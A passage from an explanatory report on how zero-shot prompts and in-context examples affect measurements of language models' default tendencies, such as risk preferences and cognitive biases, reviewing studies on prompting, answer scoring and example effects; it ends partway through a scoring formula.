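# Zero-Shot Prompts, In-Context Examples and the Measurement of a Language Model's Default Tendencies

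## What zero-shot prompts, in-context examples and default tendencies are

A large language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some researchers study how these models make choices rather than how much they know. For example, they might test whether a model prefers a safe payment to a gamble, or tends to pick whichever option comes first. To test this, they must write a prompt and decide whether to include worked examples. A zero-shot prompt states the task and the question with no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few before the question.

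A question about risk from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of prompt matters. Lightly adapted, it offers three options: A, $10 for certain; B, a 50% chance of $30; C, a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. One prompt contains only this question. Another puts four similar questions about other sums of money before it, each with the answer "A" already filled in. In an invented example, a model picks A in 53% of runs with the first prompt and 75% with the second. What does each figure measure?

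The 53% might reflect the model's preference for certainty, but it might also include runs in which the model misread the task or favoured the letter A. If the examples cleared up a misreading, the 75% might be the better estimate. But the model may instead have picked up a rule from the examples, and if the certain payment is always option A, they fit "take the safe option" and "answer A" equally well. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of these happened.

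### The terms

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set most of the vocabulary in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. They compared a zero-shot condition, in which the model receives only an instruction in ordinary language, with a one-shot condition (a single demonstration) and a few-shot condition (as many demonstrations as the model's input could hold, typically 10 to 100). Researchers now write "k-shot" for a prompt with k examples, and k is often well below ten. Each in-context example pairs a question with an answer, called its label. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same in all three conditions. Because k counts only the examples in the prompt, a question about gambles can be zero-shot even though the model's training text may have included thousands of gambles.

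"In-context learning" is a looser term. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, says that practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to learn something new. A broader definition is more useful for measurement, one that includes any change in a model's answers caused by material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Under this definition, a model that starts answering A because four examples in the prompt have the answer A has learned in context, even if it has acquired no skill.

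A heuristic is a shortcut rule that produces an answer from part of the information given. For example, "take the certain payment" ignores the size and odds of the other options. A model's default tendency is the distribution of answers it gives under a stated baseline prompt, which is roughly what researchers mean when they call a heuristic or bias "intrinsic" to a model. The prompt must be stated because the 53% figure can't be interpreted without it.

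Default tendencies belong with propensities, which differ from capabilities. Capability evaluations, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) puts it, concern what a system can and cannot do. A propensity is what the system tends to do when nobody steers it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they take the standard formula from psychological testing,

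P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one (and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1):

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Success is now likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. On the risk question, a reckless model chooses the $500 and an overcautious one chooses the $10, so both miss the option with the best average return.

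Giving a model four examples is legitimate when testing whether it can compare gambles, because a correct comparison made after seeing them is still correct. But when a researcher wants to know which gamble the model tends to take, the same examples may produce the behaviour being measured. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deliberately shifted the propensities of six model families in either direction and measured the change. They also found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, so propensities can be shifted but are not just noise.

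Contamination has two meanings here. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use "data contamination" for cases where the training set contains the exact test question, so a model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Example contamination is the part of a measured tendency that comes from the examples in the prompt. Fixing one does not fix the other. Testing a model on a question written after its training prevents data contamination, but four examples that all answer A can still bias the reply towards A. Deleting the examples removes that bias, but the model may still recall the answer to a question it has memorised.

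### The effect of examples, in symbols

Write x for the instruction and question together, y for an answer, and D for the list of examples. Then p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to the zero-shot prompt, and p(y | x, D) is the probability that it gives y after the examples. The effect of D is the gap between them:

effect of D on y = p(y | x, D) − p(y | x).

In the invented case, the effect on A is 0.75 − 0.53 = 0.22. The probabilities of all the answers sum to one, so the other answers lose a total of 22 percentage points. D is a list rather than a set because the order of the examples can matter as well as their labels. The effect measures how far the examples moved the answers but not why, since it could be 22 points whether the examples corrected a misreading or taught the model to say A.

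One account of where the gap comes from treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from training. To predict the next word well, a model must infer what sort of document it is in: a short biography, say, tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists names with nationalities lets the model infer the shared pattern in the same way. Simplified, and with t standing for a possible task, their formula is

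p(y | x, D) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | x, D).

The answer is a weighted average over possible tasks. Each task's weight, p(t | x, D), is proportional to its prior (its weight before any evidence) times how well the task fits the examples and the question.

A toy calculation shows how this can produce the two percentages above. Suppose there are only two possible tasks, "state a preference", under which the model answers A half the time, and "answer A", under which it always does. With no examples, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of "state a preference", so the model answers A with probability 16/17 × ½ + 1/17 × 1, or about 0.53. An example labelled A is twice as likely under "answer A", so each one doubles that task's odds. After four such examples the odds are even, and the model answers A with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. The model's attitude to risk is the same under both prompts. Even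 the zero-shot figure is slightly off, since the model's preference in this example is exactly 50%. Inferring a model's prior from its answers is a separate problem.

The Bayesian reading is a hypothesis about models, and the evidence on it is mixed. Xie and colleagues proved their result only for training text that comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that emit one symbol after another) and for prompts whose task is distinct enough from the alternatives. They then reproduced the behaviour in small networks on synthetic data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly cautions that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

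In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea in a setting closer to ordinary use. In their model, the log odds of a task after the examples equal its log prior odds plus the log of how much better it fits the examples than the alternative does. When they fitted this model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of yes/no questions about persona, with up to 128 examples, its predictions correlated with held-out answer probabilities at r = 0.98. The model lets the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, unlike the steady doubling in the toy case.

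However, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a condition that a Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. If the model generates further data points itself before making its prediction, the prediction should stay the same on average, since the model has received no new information. In three synthetic experiments with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the paper found settings in which the prediction drifted, particularly over longer generated sequences. The findings are compatible, because a Bayesian curve can track how answers shift as examples accumulate even if the model fails a strict test of coherence. The formula is safer as a way to track what effects examples might have than as a description of how the model works internally.

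### What a bare question is to a model

The zero-shot term p(y | x) depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to continue text, so the most likely continuation of a bare question may be an answer or another question, as on an exam sheet. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests, so it normally replies to the question.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on base models with 500 mathematics questions. They presented each question alone and inside templates, which use fixed wording to frame the question as a request to an assistant. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested. The Llama and DeepSeek models all answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5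 base models answered every question even without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's training text already contained questions joined to answers, which would make "base model" a less reliable label.

The framing changed accuracy too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks on bare questions, 23.8% after four examples, and 0.0% with the prompt template from DeepSeek's R1 work. These scores measure capability, but the same problem applies to measuring tendencies. "Zero-shot" covers many different prompts, so anyone reporting a baseline has to specify which one they used.

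### Two ways to read the answer

Researchers can estimate p(y | x) by sampling many replies to the prompt, sorting them into A, B and C, and calculating the share of each. They can also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "A", "B" and "C" at the end of the prompt. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes both methods. With generated text, researchers must map a sentence such as "the polarity is negative" to the label "negative". They can skip this step if they choose the most probable of the permitted labels instead.

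In instruction-tuned models, the most likely option letter can often differ from the answer the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on survey questions about public issues and found that they differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal instead of a letter, and the letter probabilities then describe an opening that it rarely writes.

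One of their prompts included a dummy example of the format, with placeholder options and the answer "C". With this prompt, Llama2-70b-Chat's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the dummy example skewed the first-token results far more than the written ones. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt and warned against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

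Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the probability that a model assigns to a word after a sentence with its answer when asked which word is most likely to come next. The direct probabilities generally did as well or better. This seems to conflict with what Wang and colleagues found, but Hu and Levy scored the words themselves, in Flan-T5 and GPT-3 models, whereas Wang and colleagues scored option letters that stood in for an answer. Direct probabilities work best when the thing being studied is itself a continuation of text.

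The choice between reading a model's token probabilities and sampling its answers often depends on access. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that most providers expose log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and that sampling can take thousands of calls to estimate rare answers reliably. A high probability on the first token is also weak evidence of a strong preference. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995, yet its accuracy hardly changed when the experimenters forced a different opening.

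### From few-shot to zero-shot

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting standard. Its accuracy on the quiz dataset TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more, and the differences between the conditions often widened as models grew. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot condition "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not know what format the asker has in mind. Instruction tuning later made zero-shot prompting workable, because models trained to follow requests often needed only a plain description of the task. Xiao and Zhu, for example, give a general template for extracting information in which the user fills in little more than the instruction and the text. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the words "Let's think step by step", with no examples, to raise the accuracy of text-davinci-002,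 an InstructGPT model, on the arithmetic dataset MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. These results about capability make examples less necessary for getting a task done, but they don't settle whether examples belong in a measurement of what a model does by default.

There are three positions on how to measure a model's default tendencies. The first is that researchers should leave out examples, because a model learns from whatever examples it sees and the measurement then reflects those examples. The second is that researchers should include examples, because if a model misunderstands a question asked without them, its answer reflects the misunderstanding rather than its tendency. The third is that neither kind of prompt uncovers the real tendency, because a tendency exists only relative to a context, so researchers should report how the answers vary across contexts.

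## The case for measuring without examples

Researchers who leave worked examples out of a prompt usually want to know what a model learned in training. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used zero-shot prompts in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* to test what the models had already learned, rather than their "in-context adaptation to the task".

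They studied pragmatics, the part of meaning that goes beyond the literal words. In one item, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The model must choose what she might mean from four options: she wants him to take the garbage out (the intended answer), she wants to know his plans (the literal one), or one of two distractors, which are wrong readings loosely connected to the story. This item belongs to the task on indirect requests. The other six tasks covered white lies, irony, metaphor, jokes, evasive replies to questions, and whether two sentences form a coherent story.

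Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people who had answered the same questions, and gave both groups nearly identical instructions. The main difference was that the models' version replaced a request to answer quickly with a sentence listing the option numbers. Adding worked examples to only the models' prompts would have made the instructions less comparable.

Two of the larger models, Flan-T5 XL and text-davinci-002, usually picked the intended answer. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the literal reading over the distractors, much as people did. Examples in the prompt could have hidden this pattern. One solved item about the garbage bag would show that the asker wants the non-literal reading, so a model could stop making literal errors without understanding indirect requests any better.

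Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, reasoned the same way about idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the US government). They wanted to predict when a model would misread a sentence before it answered, and they used zero-shot prompts to evaluate it in its "unaltered state". One of their signals is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token is given everything before it:

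surprisal(t_i) = −log₂ P(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)).

A word's surprisal depends on everything before it, including any examples in the prompt, so adding examples could change the surprisal of every word in the sentence. The instruction also comes before the sentence, and Mi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it shapes their measurements, so the model is unaltered only in the sense that no examples in the prompt have influenced it.

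Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, left out examples to isolate the effect of cognitive biases that users write into their prompts. They asked each question in a neutral form, then again with text added at the end, such as "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious to hear what you think." Because neither version contained examples, they could attribute a change in accuracy to the added text.

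### Three arguments against examples

There are three separate arguments for leaving examples out, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the others.

Examples can teach the behaviour that a researcher wants to measure. The four examples in the invented risk case, which all had the answer "A", could have done this. Sun and Kok found that even part of a pattern can affect a model's answers. In one condition, they added a string of repeated option letters that pointed to the wrong answer, with no questions attached. On a task about whether sentences about sports were plausible, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 79.67% to 62.54% and GPT-4's from 82% to 77.67%. The result supports the concern about examples, although a string of letters is not a worked example and both models are several generations old. GPT-4's smaller drop also suggests that stronger models may be less affected.

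Examples add variance as well, even if they favour no answer on average. A researcher who has a pool of 20 examples and uses four at a time can build 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 different prompts, counting different orders separately. Write q(D) for the probability that the model gives a certain answer after the list of examples D. If the researcher picks one list at random and collects n independent replies to it, the variance of the measured share is

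Var(q(D)) + E[q(D)(1 − q(D))] / n.

Collecting more replies shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose q(D) averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across lists. With 1,000 replies to one prompt, the second term contributes an error of about 1.5 points, but the total error is still about 10. Averaging over many lists would reduce the first term, and leaving out the examples removes it entirely. Averaging doesn't solve the teaching problem if all the lists teach the model the same thing.

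Finally, an example shows the model which answer the experimenter expects. This can happen even when there is no pattern of letters to copy. Suppose a prompt includes four example questions about gambles, two answered A and two answered B, and the answer is always the option with the higher average payout. The examples still reveal that the asker cares about average payout. A model trained to follow requests may then choose by average payout, even if it would otherwise have taken the certain payment. Psychologists have a similar problem when participants guess the purpose of a study and adjust their answers to fit.

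The evidence for this third argument is indirect. When Sun and Kok added the sentence suggesting B, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the sports task fell by 7.34 points and GPT-4's by 0.67. On questions about company finances, the accuracy of the open model Mistral-7B fell from 74.62% to 51.94%. Suggesting A instead lowered Mistral's accuracy by only 2.44 points, which was within the margin of error, so the model was not simply following whatever the user suggested. These sentences also state an expectation that an example would only imply. A hint about what the asker wants can also be useful if the question alone is ambiguous.

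### How researchers have checked the choice

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected answers from 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models the same way. They preferred zero-shot prompts because few-shot results are sensitive to the choice and order of examples. But models often reply to a bare question in a form that a program can't score. They tested how serious this problem was in a small experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, on Civil Comments, a benchmark for labeling online comments as toxic or not. They gave the model zero, two or four examples, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message) that told it to respond only with "True" or "False".

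Without the system prompt, almost none of the zero-shot replies were scorable. Adding examples fixed much of this problem, but the model's predictions moved towards an even split as the number of examples rose. Half the examples had the label "True", compared with 10.8% of the real comments. With the system prompt, nearly every reply was scorable even without examples, and adding them barely changed the predictions. Desai and colleagues therefore used zero-shot prompts with a system prompt.

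This supports their choice, but less strongly than it first appears, because the examples did no visible harm once the system prompt had set the format. The experiment therefore doesn't show that examples always distort answers. It suggests that an instruction can often replace examples needed only to fix the format, though one small model on one benchmark can't establish how often. In the main study, Desai and colleagues had to exclude four benchmarks because models did not follow the answer format, even though all four had system prompts.

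Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, checked the choice on newer models. They studied how people and models interpret "this" and "that" and their Chinese equivalents. In a typical question, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit. Ava says, "Eat that plate of fruit," and the model must work out which plates remain: the one near Ava, the one near Irie, the one in the middle, or "all of the above". People almost never chose the last option, because someone has just eaten the fruit on one plate, but the models often did.

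Before the main study, the researchers compared five prompting strategies on 20 questions:

- a plain zero-shot question
- the same question with a line requesting a set answer format and a brief reason
- the question followed by "Let's think step by step"
- a few-shot prompt, which in this case had a single example
- a prompt that told the model it was a household robot

They ran each strategy three times with five models in two languages, for 3,000 responses. They concluded that the differences between strategies were small, inconsistent and within the variation between runs. They chose the zero-shot prompt with the format line, and also argued that this prompt was closer to how people approach the task, since people answer without seeing examples first.

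The results are less settled than that conclusion suggests. For four of the five models, the share of answers that included only "all of the above" was:

| Model and language | Plain question | One example | Format line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 48.3% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Chinese | 43.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | 58.3% | 48.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese | 43.3% | 23.3% | 38.3% |
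| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 16.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | 21.7% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, English | 41.7% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Chinese | 58.3% | 46.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage comes from 60 replies, so the difference between two percentages near 50% has a standard error of about nine points from sampling noise alone. Most of the gaps in the table could therefore be noise, but a real effect of 10 points could also easily go undetected. The 25-point gap between GPT-5.1's English results with one example and with the format line is harder to dismiss as noise, although it is the largest of many possible comparisons. Wang, Chersoni and Huang report no statistical test of their claim.

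Most of that gap comes from the format line. Compared with the plain question, the example lowered GPT-5.1's share by 5 points, while the format line raised it by 20. For Claude in Chinese, the example had a larger effect than the format line. The comparison therefore doesn't show that examples are harmless, but it gives some reason to think that two zero-shot prompts can differ as much as a zero-shot and a one-shot prompt. The broader finding depends less on the choice of prompt, since every strategy in the table produced "all of the above" far more often than people did.

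### Eight biases in 45 models

Zero-shot prompts are easy to use at scale. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases. They wrote 220 scenario templates, filled in each one 25 times with different details, and presented each of the resulting 5,500 scenarios at five levels of detail. The paper describes prompts with instructions and background information but mentions no worked examples. Running some models at several temperatures (settings that control how random the replies are) brought the total to 2,887,500 responses.

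One of their illustrations resembles the risk question from the start of this report. A player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble pays 150 coins on average, so taking the certain payment counts as biased.

Averaged over the eight biases, the share of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Results for individual biases varied more. Gemma-2-27b gave essentially no answers consistent with confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes), while Gemma-2-9b gave answers consistent with framing bias (being swayed by how a choice is presented) 84.2% of the time.

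A model can give a bias-consistent answer just by guessing. Knipper and colleagues illustrate interpretation bias with someone who enters a room where people start laughing and must decide whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random guessing would look biased two-thirds of the time. Some of the smallest models' high scores may therefore reflect guessing or confusion rather than a heuristic, and we can't tell which by leaving out examples.

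### From "no examples" to "intrinsic"

The inference from a zero-shot result to an intrinsic property of the model works best for capabilities. A model that understands an indirect request without examples didn't need them. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have misunderstood the task. A tendency has no correct answer, so no response can give the same reassurance. Scoring can also make a tendency look like a lack of knowledge. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

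Even when the measurement reflects training, it may not show which part of training matters. Six of the seven models that Hu and colleagues tested had received further training after learning to predict text. For the Flan-T5 models, this covered about 1,800 tasks. GPT-2, the only base model, performed at chance, but it was also the smallest. The researchers say their experiments can't separate the effects of different kinds of training. A zero-shot result describes one trained model, and another model built on the same base might behave differently.

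The wording of the prompt matters too. Knipper and colleagues found that answers consistent with availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) fell from 27.8% at the lowest level of prompt detail to 12.9% at the fourth. Overattribution (blaming behaviour on someone's character rather than their circumstances) rose from 33.3% at the lowest level to 47.7% at the third. It isn't obvious which of these percentages, if any, should count as the default. Prompts at the third and fourth levels often asked for answers that were "objective", "accurate" or "fair", and the model can infer from such words what the experimenter hopes to see, just as it might from an example.

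System prompts can do this more directly. For FtDA, a fairness benchmark, Desai and colleagues used a system prompt that warns the model that considering protected characteristics is illegal and could lead to a lawsuit. If a model then treated everyone alike, the warning might be the reason. A short instruction to answer "True" or "False" is much less likely to suggest a particular answer, but it still rules out replies such as "it depends", which might be the model's usual response.

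The order of the options is easier to handle. Hu and colleagues made five versions of each item with the options in random order, in case a model favoured a number such as "1" regardless of its meaning. Shuffling stops this habit from consistently helping one option, but the habit still dilutes the result. Suppose a model picks whichever of three options comes first in a fraction h of its replies, and otherwise chooses the certain payment with probability r. Over all orders, the measured share is

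(1 − h) · r + h/3.

With r = 0.7 and h = 0.2, this gives about 63% instead of 70%. The shuffled average is fairer than the result from any single order, but it still understates the preference.

All of these measurements also leave out longer conversations, which may change a model's answers. Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tasks, so their results describe only a model's first reply.

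## The case for measuring with examples

A model's reply to a question without examples may reflect how it interpreted the question more than how it tends to answer. Researchers put examples in the prompt to try to remove this problem. For instance, when a model is given a choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, the intended question could be which option it would take, which pays most on average, or which a careful adviser would recommend. If the model guesses wrong, it answers a different question, and collecting more replies makes the measurement more precise without correcting the misreading.

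Experimenters usually explain the task to human participants, and often run a few practice trials before they record anything. The argument for measuring with examples is that they give a model the same kind of preparation.

The argument comes down to a trade between two errors. Suppose a model that understands the question chooses the certain payment with probability r. If it misreads a fraction m of the questions, and chooses the certain payment with probability g when it does, the measured share is

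(1 − m) · r + m · g.

With r = 0.7, m = 0.3 and g = 1/3, this gives 59%, which is 11 points too low. Examples reduce the misreadings to a smaller fraction m′, but they may also shift the preference itself by some amount s, so the share becomes

(1 − m′) · (r + s) + m′ · g.

If examples cut misreadings to 5%, they improve the measurement unless they raise the preference by more than about 13 points or lower it by more than about 10. The case for examples is therefore strongest when models often misread bare questions and the examples have little other effect.

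### People and models with the same instructions

In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did about equally well with sensible, irrelevant and misleading prompts. They took this as a reason to doubt that models use instructions as people do, but they had assumed rather than tested how people would behave. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested how both people and models respond to instructions that are unhelpful or wrong.

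The new study used natural language inference, a task in which the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another passage. Each item contained a passage, an instruction and a second sentence, and the only possible answers were "Yes" and "No". There were four kinds of instruction:

- instructive, such as asking whether we are justified in saying the second sentence
- misleading, such as asking whether the second sentence is grammatically correct
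- irrelevant, such as a remark that single-family zoning is bad for American cities
- empty, with nothing added to the two texts

For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose items on which the two tasks had opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The instruction asks whether the next sentence, which calls a female rabbit a buck, has lots of similar words. Someone who follows the instruction answers "Yes", while someone who judges whether the sentence follows from the passage answers "No".

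Each participant saw one test item, then four control items that checked whether they could do the tasks. Because the controls came afterwards, they couldn't influence the answer to the test item. The researchers removed people who answered too fast, which left 504 participants. They gave the same 194 test items to T0++ and Flan-T5, two instruction-tuned models with 11 billion parameters each, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

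People generally followed misleading instructions. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, they answered that question and so scored 0 on the inference task. With the same instruction, T0++ and GPT-4 scored a perfect 1 on inference, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, so the models were often doing inference when the instruction asked for something else. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though its results varied widely between instructions.

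This result supports the worry about bare questions, even for models trained to follow requests. A researcher using the same-meaning prompt to study how T0++ judges paraphrases would have recorded its answers to a different question. But the models are from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4's results suggest the problem was already shrinking.

The irrelevant instructions produced a different result. After a remark about how annoying inflections are, people scored 0.79 on inference, compared with 0.83 for T0++ and Flan-T5, 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for GPT-4. People seemed to treat inference as a default task when the instruction gave them nothing to do. Webson and colleagues therefore argued that a model doing the same is probably behaving sensibly. The result also means that leaving the task open doesn't produce a neutral measurement, since the reader supplies one.

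### What feedback did to people

In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues tested how people respond to something like a few-shot prompt. Undergraduates answered 32 items in a row under a single instruction. In one condition they learned after each item whether they had answered correctly, and the researchers always scored them on inference, whatever the instruction asked. In the other condition they got no feedback.

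A participant who was told to judge paraphrases and got no feedback did as instructed, and scored poorly on inference. Another participant, who got the same instruction but also received feedback, soon switched to inference. This person noticed that the second sentence didn't need to cover everything in the passage, which is the main difference between the two tasks.

The instruction to judge grammar was harder to reconcile with the feedback. One participant worked out that the task was really to judge whether the statement was true given the passage, while another stayed confused and scored much lower. Even without feedback, the items changed how people understood the instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so "Yes" was always correct, and one participant concluded that "grammar" might also cover whether a statement was valid.

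Only eight people received feedback, spread over five instructions, so the pilot can't show how common any of this is. These people also answered each question before seeing the correct answer, whereas a model reads examples that are already solved. But the pilot does illustrate both sides of the argument about examples. Feedback overrode the written instruction and so helped people find the task the experimenters were scoring. If the answers had followed an accidental pattern, people might have adopted that pattern instead.

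### Which evidence to trust

In an appendix, Webson and colleagues asked whether few-shot or zero-shot evidence should count for more. They drew on Andrew Lampinen's 2022 argument that few of the texts a model learns to imitate were written to answer academic tests, so a bare question can leave it unclear what should come next. The text could reasonably continue with a joke mocking the question or with "a blank line for someone to fill in the answer". Instruction tuning solves part of this problem.

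The appendix also considers how the testing of humans affects fairness to models. The researchers tried hard to make the human responses as close to zero-shot as possible, but admitted that the result was contrived. People don't usually learn from instructions this way, and participants in cognitive science experiments often get practice trials first.

The researchers who tested models on indirect requests and on "this" and "that" made the opposite argument about fairness, that models should answer without examples because people do. But people and models given the same text can have different amounts of information. Before the first item, Webson and colleagues told participants that they would answer five yes-or-no questions about short paragraphs and earn an extra 10 cents for each correct answer. Participants also knew what a paid online study was like.

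Some participants had taken part in similar studies before. In another pilot, the researchers compared 29 people who said they had never done language-research tasks with 67 people who weren't screened for such experience. The newcomers followed misleading instructions more strictly. The results, which Webson and colleagues called inconclusive, suggest that a person's answer to a single question may still reflect examples from earlier studies.

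They concluded that few-shot tests are probably the more productive way to probe a model's "true competence". They granted that such tests are less controlled in other ways, because researchers must account for the effects of the examples, which can be counterintuitive. They also warned against ignoring zero-shot evidence, since many studies had found models insensitive to instructions across tasks, model sizes and kinds of training. They did not extend their recommendation to measuring preferences or biases.

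### An ability that zero-shot tests missed

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, give a clear case of examples revealing something a zero-shot test would miss. They told a model that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla. A model that can apply a known animal's properties to a new word should assign "has a flat tail" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax". Without examples, five open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters performed at chance, even when the prompt included instructions.

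Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added examples, up to six. The animals, properties and invented words in the examples never appeared in the test questions, so the models couldn't succeed by repeating an answer from the examples. A researcher with only the zero-shot results might have concluded that these models couldn't make the inference at all.

In each set of examples, the correct word was always in the same position, either first or second, so a model could learn to choose that position instead of learning to pass on properties. To distinguish the two, the researchers tested every model on questions where choosing that position gave the right answer and on questions where it gave the wrong one.

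With the original sentences, most models did well whether the position rule worked or failed. Exceptions included Llama-2-13b, which, after two examples and no instructions, scored 84% when the rule worked and 62% when it failed. The rule had much more influence when the researchers turned the sentences into questions, asking "Which one of them has a flat tail?" and comparing the probabilities of "wug" and "dax". OPT-6.7b then scored 100% when the rule worked and close to 0% when it failed. Its average was about 50%, the same as random guessing, even though position almost completely determined its answers.

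Mistral-7b mostly did not follow the position rule, especially with instructions. Without instructions, it scored 82% and 65% after six examples. The difference between the models shows that the same examples can clarify a task for one model and mislead another.

Misra and colleagues had predicted that the question format would be more vulnerable, because the model must output one of the two words whose order provides the shortcut. Researchers measuring tendencies often ask for an option letter, and an answer of "A" or "B" is tied just as directly to any pattern in the examples' labels. The models tested were small and dated from 2019 to 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

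### Current practice in capability testing

Evaluation bodies accept that a poor prompt can hide an ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a prompt that works badly for a model "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". It recommends capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a test draws out the ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

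NAAIMES suggests making instructions less ambiguous, adjusting the format and changing settings such as reasoning effort. These suggestions support the diagnosis behind the case for examples, but they also offer other remedies. To guard against prompts that suit only the test questions, NAAIMES advises evaluators to divide the questions into separate sets. As a starting point, they might experiment by hand on two to five questions, tune the prompt on 70 to 80% of the questions, and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30%.

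Examples are still useful when a task is hard to describe in words. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse data from experiments on materials. Its 190 questions use simulated spectra, which are grids of numbers that show how strong a signal is at different energies. In one question, the model is given three datasets, each with its Fermi energy (a reference level for the electrons in a material), and has to find the Fermi energy of a fourth. The prompt describes the task briefly, and the model has to work out a method from the examples.

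Wong and colleagues chose this design so that scores would depend less on the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. The examples take up about 100,000 tokens and the instructions at most a few hundred, so the exact wording of the instructions should matter less. The researchers couldn't test how the number of examples affected scores, because adding examples would also have made the prompt longer or forced them to use less detailed data.

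In preliminary tests, however, models sometimes repeated the examples' answers instead of analysing the new dataset. The researchers responded by making sure that the correct answer never matched an example's answer. For a single number, they score a response x against the true value x₀ as

score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²),

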